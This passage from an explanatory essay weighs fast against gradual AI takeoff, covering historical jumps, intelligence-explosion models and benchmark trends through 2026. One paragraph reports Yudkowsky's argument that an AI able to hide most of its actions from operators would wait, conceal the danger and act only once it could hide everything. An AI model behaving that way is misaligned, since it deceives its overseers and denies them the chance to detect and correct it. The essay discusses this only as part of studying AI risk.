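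Yudkowsky thinks AI investment could be concentrated in the wrong place. Plenty of people were spending money on vehicles when the Wright brothers built their plane, and armies were spending far more on weapons than physicists spent on the first nuclear reactor. The AI system that matters might likewise come from an obscure part of a trillion-dollar industry. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could know but few do, and says Christiano's argument holds only if AI has no secrets left.

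Christiano's claim is hard to test partly because people can disagree about what counts as a field. After any jump, a defender of the claim could say that few people had been working in that particular area. In 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many more were working on flight of any kind, including balloons and airships. In a version that is easier to test, Christiano says that a technology few people are working on will rarely overtake the best existing one, quickly and by surprise, at something people care about a lot. He accepts that this sometimes happens, but thinks it accounts for a small share of progress.

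Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology will usually come first, but he does not accept that its effects will be only slightly smaller. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. The physicists in Chicago who built the first reactor able to sustain a chain reaction did have one that almost could, but only an hour earlier.

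I think the reactor is the better example, because it separates the order of events from the time between them. Christiano's argument requires the weaker AI to arrive early enough to be put to work, probably years ahead, while Yudkowsky would not be surprised if the gap were days. Both views are compatible with a worse version coming first. The competition Christiano describes and the time it takes to train and improve large models make a gap of years more likely. A gap of days becomes more likely if some process, such as AI improving itself, behaves differently once it passes a critical point.

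Yudkowsky also describes a threshold effect in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have a reason to wait, because acting would get it caught, while an AI that could hide everything would have no such reason. The two might be very close in ability, and the first might be only two hours older, but it would never do anything to reveal the danger. People would therefore have to find the weaker AI by testing it, since they could not count on it to cause a smaller disaster first. This argument doesn't refute Christiano's claim about the abilities themselves.

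**Choice of measure**

Yudkowsky's doubt that people will know at the time what to plot came up in a dispute about GPT-3. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that the test couldn't be used to predict when models would become useful, because the scores alone don't show why a model scoring 0.80 should be useful when one scoring 0.90 is largely useless and one scoring 0.95 is a toy.

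Yudkowsky accused gradualists of playing a shell game in which they point to a score that changes smoothly, then tell people to expect smooth changes in abilities that have no known relation to it. Christiano replied that he would happily make gradualist predictions about abilities too, including the jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it and its results on any existing benchmark. He said that if Yudkowsky thought none of these mattered, Yudkowsky should propose something else to measure.

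Christiano has the stronger argument about abilities that companies sell, because customers and competitors will track them closely. Yudkowsky has a point about abilities that nobody can safely try out in full, such as taking over a country, because there will be no record of slightly smaller takeovers to extrapolate from. Researchers could still test for the skills a takeover would need, but they would have to guess how much of each skill was enough.

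### How often past technologies have jumped

Yudkowsky and Christiano both argue from history, and each can find examples that support his view. Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, while Christiano cites chess programs, computers and ships. AI Impacts tried to get better evidence by examining many technologies in the same way.

The researchers began with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump. They thought of some themselves, searched for others and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each invention, they chose measures with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton a person could clean in a day. They then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came, and judged whether that trend had been clear enough for the departure to mean much. They called the clear cases "robust".

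*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 areas. In 20 of the trends, at least one record came ten or more years early, and in 15 at least one came a century or more early. Many of these jumps appeared in patchy or erratic data. Only 12 trends, or 32%, had a robust jump of at least a century. Ten events caused these jumps, and the paper discusses possible causes of each. Two were the *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, whose designers used a new theory to make the bridge unusually long and thin. The table shows the other eight.

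| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Egypt's first colossal stone building began a burst of pyramids |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed after about a month |
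| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes could finally fly far enough |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics, a critical mass and huge investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | An unpowered missile must go very fast to travel that far |
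| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Scientists had just discovered a new class of materials |

Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. Something similar could happen with an AI that does a job very quickly but makes too many mistakes for anyone to use it. Once its error rate fell far enough, the time needed for that job would drop abruptly.

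People could sometimes have predicted such jumps. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and basic physics shows roughly how fast a missile must go to cross an ocean. Grace concludes that someone watching these trends could have predicted the 1957 jump. The superconductor would have been much harder to predict, because the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, and the new material worked at more than 90.

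How often jumps occurred also depended on what the researchers measured. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while all other trends averaged 0.7. None of the six trends in how well a product did its main job contained a jump of a century or more. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

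For AI, this suggests that overall usefulness is less likely to jump than any particular skill. That somewhat supports Christiano's argument, which is about usefulness. It is less reassuring about danger, which might depend on one skill, such as finding flaws in software or deceiving people.

On average, each trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years. Because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. At that rate, a given measure of AI would have about a 2% chance of jumping ahead by a century or more of progress over 20 years. If 50 measures mattered and moved independently, the chance that at least one would jump would be about 63%. Measures of AI tend to rise together, so the true figure would be lower, but a low rate for each measure doesn't mean that a jump in at least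 one is unlikely.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. Grace presents this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than the old trend resuming from a higher level.

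The study contains little direct evidence about AI. Chess programs showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, but the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Two trends are too few to show whether AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies, and both concern narrow tasks rather than general intelligence.

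It is also unclear which technologies AI most resembles. Nuclear weapons were a jump because they used a new source of energy and needed a critical mass. People who understood the physics had good reason to expect a large effect, so a low average rate of jumps across all technologies should not have reassured them. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a similar threshold. Christiano says he would be fairly persuaded by arguments as strong as those for nuclear weapons, but hasn't seen any for AI. Before finishing the study, AI Impacts had called the rate of large jumps "extremely low" and found no convincing reason to expect them to be more common in AI. Grace later thought jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

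### The probabilities each side gave

In 2021, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, defining it as world output doubling in one year without first having doubled over four years. He gave 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. In a later comment on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised the first figure to between 40% and 50%. Most of the increase came from cases close to the boundary, such as output doubling over four and a half years instead of four. His probability that AI would leap ahead almost from nowhere had continued to fall, to below 10%.

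Yudkowsky called it "massively overdetermined" that world output would not double over four years before AI transformed everything, though he gave no number. He expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a superintelligence kills everyone, partly because regulation would stop earlier AI from doing much for the economy. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance after the debate, down about 4%.

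By these figures, Christiano is closer to Yudkowsky than the labels "slow" and "fast" suggest. Ngo observes that even Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than anything in mainstream views. He would rather compare both men with people who expect AI only to raise economic growth to a higher steady rate. Davidson also expects mostly continuous progress, but in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* he gives about a 15% chance that a continuous takeoff would last less than a year by his measure, and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five years.

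Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to settle the matter by betting, because their forecasts can look the same until shortly before the end. They did find a few differences. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. Yudkowsky also found it hard to reconcile trillions of dollars of AI investment and revenue with his model. Months later they agreed on a bet about when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, though they differed only modestly on the odds. Alexander wasn't sure how the result would bear on takeoff.

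## Whether AI doing AI research would cause a sudden acceleration

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that AI will speed up AI research, and that the resulting better AI will speed it up further. They disagree about how strong this feedback loop would be and how abruptly it would start.

In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until machines vastly exceeded human intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the key issue was "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence an AI gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky wanted each side of the debate to express its assumptions as a curve, so that evidence from human evolution, computer chips or chess programs could refute them.

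### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the argument in two steps. First, AI systems get better and faster at research, which has much the same effect as hiring more researchers. Second, this larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but if AI matched human experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's chips could do the work of at least millions.

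AI could also design better chips, or build and run the factories that make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats these as separate feedback loops. Both are slower than the software loop because new chips take years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can start using a better model almost immediately. Most of the argument is therefore about whether software alone could cause an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips.

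### When progress speeds up

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be the total research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use an equation that economists developed for scientific progress in general. In its simplest form it is:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

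While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, doubling A also doubles R. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 when progress accelerates. When growth is steady, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

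Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, r is 0.75, 1 or 1.5 respectively. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of A | Months if r = 0.75 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
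| 5th | 10.4 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 6th | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 11th | 24.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

When r is 1.5, software improves 32-fold in the first 23 months, another 32-fold in the next 12, and another 32-fold in the 6 after that. Neither this curve nor the slowing one has a jump, so the loop can produce a fast takeoff without a discontinuity. The equation with r at 1.5 gives infinitely many doublings in under four years, so it must stop applying before then.

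The value of r determines only whether progress speeds up, though people sometimes treat it as determining how fast takeoff would be. An r of 1.5 could also come from a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.2, in which case the doubling time would halve after ten doublings instead of five.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either. Suppose software has been doubling every six months, r is 0.75, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 100. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes about 16 times as fast (100^0.6). It then slows down, but the next ten doublings take less than eight months, compared with five years at the old pace.

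Whether research would accelerate suddenly depends a lot on whether automation itself arrives suddenly. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, automating 90% of research would make it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% would make it 100 times as fast. Most of the gain would come from automating the last few tasks, a threshold effect that people could weaken by moving to the tasks that AI can't do.

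Making AI more efficient doesn't remove the tasks that only people can do. If an AI system can't choose a good experiment, a million copies of it can't either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models two effects of better software separately. Better software lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

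### Harder ideas, scarce chips and slow training

The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers. For AI, Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates use limited historical data, and nobody knows whether r would hold steady through improvements far larger than any in that data.

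A shortage of chips for experiments could be a more serious obstacle. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing one company's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour can substitute for computing power. In its baseline model, labour substitutes well, so an intelligence explosion could happen on existing chips. Its other model accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, and in that model extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments to large AI models, and might learn to do so better. They accept that the data can't yet settle the question.

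A middle position is that labour helps, but less than the simple equation implies. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If research effort follows the same formula and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 46%. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above about 1.8, near the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. That threshold would be lower if better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

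Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. Some of the past progress that people credit to better ideas may therefore have come from more chips, and progress of that kind would stop if the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect on estimates of r is probably small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, but he would like them to publish the data.

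Training also takes time. Frontier runs can last three months or more, and in the table's fastest column software doubles in three months by the sixth doubling. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given ability in a shorter run. Nobody knows how far these methods can go. Long training runs could also make progress less smooth while slowing it down. If AI researchers made several months' worth of discoveries while one model was training and built them all into the next, each model would be further ahead of its predecessor.

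### Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI.

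Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and such surveys should be treated with caution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Even if the fourfold figure were right, four times the labour with the same research compute would make software progress only about 2.1 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula.

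Claude is strongest where someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

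The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Claude's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. If judgment is among the last skills AI learns, people could remain the bottleneck for some time. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from routine cycles of scaling things up and fixing what breaks, and that Claude already does this well.

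The best outside evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

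METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli points instead to the chips that researchers use for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips too. He calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The feedback loop would still exist, but part of its strength would depend on a growing supply of chips, which the software-only argument assumes it does not need.

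A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1, because more research effort speeds up progress immediately whatever r is. The value of r determines whether the new pace then rises or fades. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the results count against the most extreme view of the chip shortage, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The results don't test the view he finds more plausible, that scarce chips would limit progress to several times today's pace.

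Fast algorithmic progress is also limited evidence about r. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His account shows that software has improved quickly, but estimating r also requires knowing how much research effort that took. If software became three times as efficient each year while effort doubled, r would be about 1.6. If effort instead grew fivefold, r would be about 0.7. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers,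 because nobody can estimate r well without those figures.

### Forecasts of the explosion

Davidson's 2023 forecast of a three-year takeoff came from an early detailed model of the loop. He assumed that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that an AI able to do 20% of them would need about 10,000 times less. In his model, higher spending, better chips and the automation of research closed that gap. Closing it in three years requires effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow roughly twentyfold a year. The model had no sudden step, because AI took over research tasks a few at a time.

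In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and a colleague at the research group Forethought estimated a probability of about 60% that, once AI can do all AI research, software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the probability of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, including the contribution of new chips.

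To get these figures, the researchers ran their model many times with different values of the initial speed-up, of r, and of the room left for improvement. They assumed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. Effective compute for training had been growing about tenfold a year, so this range amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. The ranges for all three inputs are rough judgments, and the probabilities can't be more reliable than those judgments.

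The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In 2025, the group replaced the forecasting models behind that scenario with the *AI Futures Model*. In the new model, AI first automates coding, then learns to choose good research directions, and then improves itself in an intelligence explosion. It predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

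In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to date the first stage by extrapolating how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers. They assume the gain above normal speed keeps doubling at a regular interval, so programmers who are 1.5 times as fast would later be 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then sharply shortened their forecasts because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress to about 1.7 times its rate without AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it an even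 chance of arriving before 2029. These forecasts could easily change again, since they moved this far because of one report with much of its evidence redacted.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published before that report, used simpler assumptions and predicted a slower change. Its inputs are what its author calls educated guesses, including that software improves fivefold a year. At that rate, AI would take between about 11 months and two and a half years to go from automating 50% of AI research to automating 73%. If that is right, research would speed up over a few years, with no single moment when AI took it over.

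At the other extreme, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the current acceleration compounded, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. Davidson treats METR's results as a strong reason to expect fully automated AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect it to set off an explosion. He thinks whether it would do so "could still go either way", and that progress would become much faster once AI did all the research, even if it never accelerated further.

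## What measurements since 2020 show

Yudkowsky and Christiano had little data when they argued about takeoff in 2021. Researchers have since measured AI progress in much more detail, so the two men's expectations can be compared with what happened. Christiano expected practical abilities to improve about as steadily as test scores, while Yudkowsky expected them to arrive in surprising bursts.

### Measures of overall ability

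Scaling laws give the smoothest curves. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted text. The error fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, when the compute was used efficiently, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. This is evidence against jumps in prediction error, but people who expect a sudden takeoff and people who expect a gradual one could both have predicted it.

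Tests of ability are more relevant, but a single test can't track AI progress for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many tests. It gives each model an ability rating and each test a difficulty rating, chosen to best fit all the scores. This puts models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

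Epoch found in December 2025 that the best score on this index had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time companies began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic also appears on this index. Such acceleration is compatible with Christiano's view, and it is stronger evidence for a short takeoff than for a discontinuous one.

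METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success varies with the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

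METR first estimated in March 2025 that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, suggested that growth had become faster. METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

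| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, larger set of tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, larger set of tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The choice of tasks affects the measured doubling time. METR's estimate for the period after 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days mostly because METR changed the tasks, though it also measured fewer models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times. None changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a systematic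 error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through this easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration in those years.

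Conditions were good for a jump in 2025, when companies greatly increased reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments that this might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps, even though several companies had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. This counts in favour of Christiano's expectation that heavy investment makes progress smoother.

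Time horizons rose more sharply in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. At the post-2023 rate, that increase would have taken about five months, so it was about two and a half months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would call it a discontinuity only if it were ten years ahead. The measurement is also very imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours.

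That was still enough to upset a forecast that had assumed the trend would continue and allowed for some acceleration. In January, Cotra's median estimate for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March she considered the forecast much too conservative, and the work-week tasks reported in November put the result near the top of her range.

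Another forecast erred in the same direction. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, noted that growth had reached about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on compute. In November, growth was still about tenfold a year. If that pace continued, the time horizon would go from a work week to a work year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, which would be fast in calendar time but involve no jump.

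*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, accepts that METR's curve is smooth but argues that this isn't reassuring. A little more uranium can turn a nuclear reaction that would have died out into a runaway one, and AI might similarly cross a threshold while its time horizon stays on trend. METR's data can't rule this out because they track past progress, which doesn't show where a threshold lies.

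METR also measures the time horizon on self-contained tasks that a computer can score, while most jobs depend on other people, earlier conversations and goals that are hard to specify. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark-based estimates had implied.

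METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgement might therefore be a missing ability that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities once models gain it, or it might improve gradually once companies find better ways to train it. We would need several years of scores on such tasks to tell which, and hardly any scores exist yet.

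### Tests that AI suddenly passed

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly than the combined measures. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) describes a test made up of coloured-square puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a test in which an AI has to learn unfamiliar games without instructions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reports how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects was at least as good as a professional's.

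| Test | Best score near its launch | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved both ARC scores in the last column. Mowshowitz quotes them from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, with 79%. It also achieved the freelance result, which Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

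In these results, abilities that were almost absent became strong within 8 to 18 months, which looks like what Yudkowsky predicted. But a low score and a later high one don't show whether the change between them was sudden. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models reached about 38% in November 2025 and 77% in February 2026. That rise was very steep but spanned several models, so it fits Christiano's account at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

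The Remote Labor Index shows how AI Impacts' measure works on such a test. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose this was the record in October 2026, one year after the first result of 2.5%. At that rate of 18.5 points a year, the next 20 points should have taken about 13 months. If Claude Fable 5.2 gained them after one month, it arrived a year early. AI Impacts requires a jump of ten years for a moderate discontinuity. One year of results is also hardly enough to establish a trend.

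Even that year may be an exaggeration, because percentages are a poor scale for progress. Suppose an AI's odds of completing a project rise tenfold every year. Its score would go from 1% to 9%, then 50%, 91% and 99%. Progress would seem slow in the first year, surge for two years and then stall, although the odds rose at a constant rate. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds rose about tenfold in the first year and another 2.6-fold with the newest model. At the first year's rate, that last step is worth about five months of progress rather than 13.

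A test's maximum score can hide a jump in ability as well as create the appearance of one. If scores already rise by 50 points a year, no result can be more than two years ahead of the trend, because there are only 100 points to gain. A model that could solve puzzles much harder than those in ARC-AGI-2 would still score 100%. METR had a similar problem before its November update. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, so those tasks no longer helped to measure it. METR called time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used then.

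People also design new tests around what current AI can't do, so scores almost inevitably start near zero, and developers then have a clear target. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, compared with 70.3% in the standard one. Some of a sudden rise in scores may therefore come from better use of an ability the model already had.

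The choice of scoring rule was also central to a dispute about "emergent abilities" in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) reported that over 92% of the apparent cases in one large collection of tests came from two all-or-nothing scoring rules. With partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size, much as the error rate does in the 100-step example. All-or-nothing scores still matter to users who need exactly the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that some abilities stayed at chance until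 a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules. Scoring explains many of the sudden rises, but some threshold effects seem to be real.

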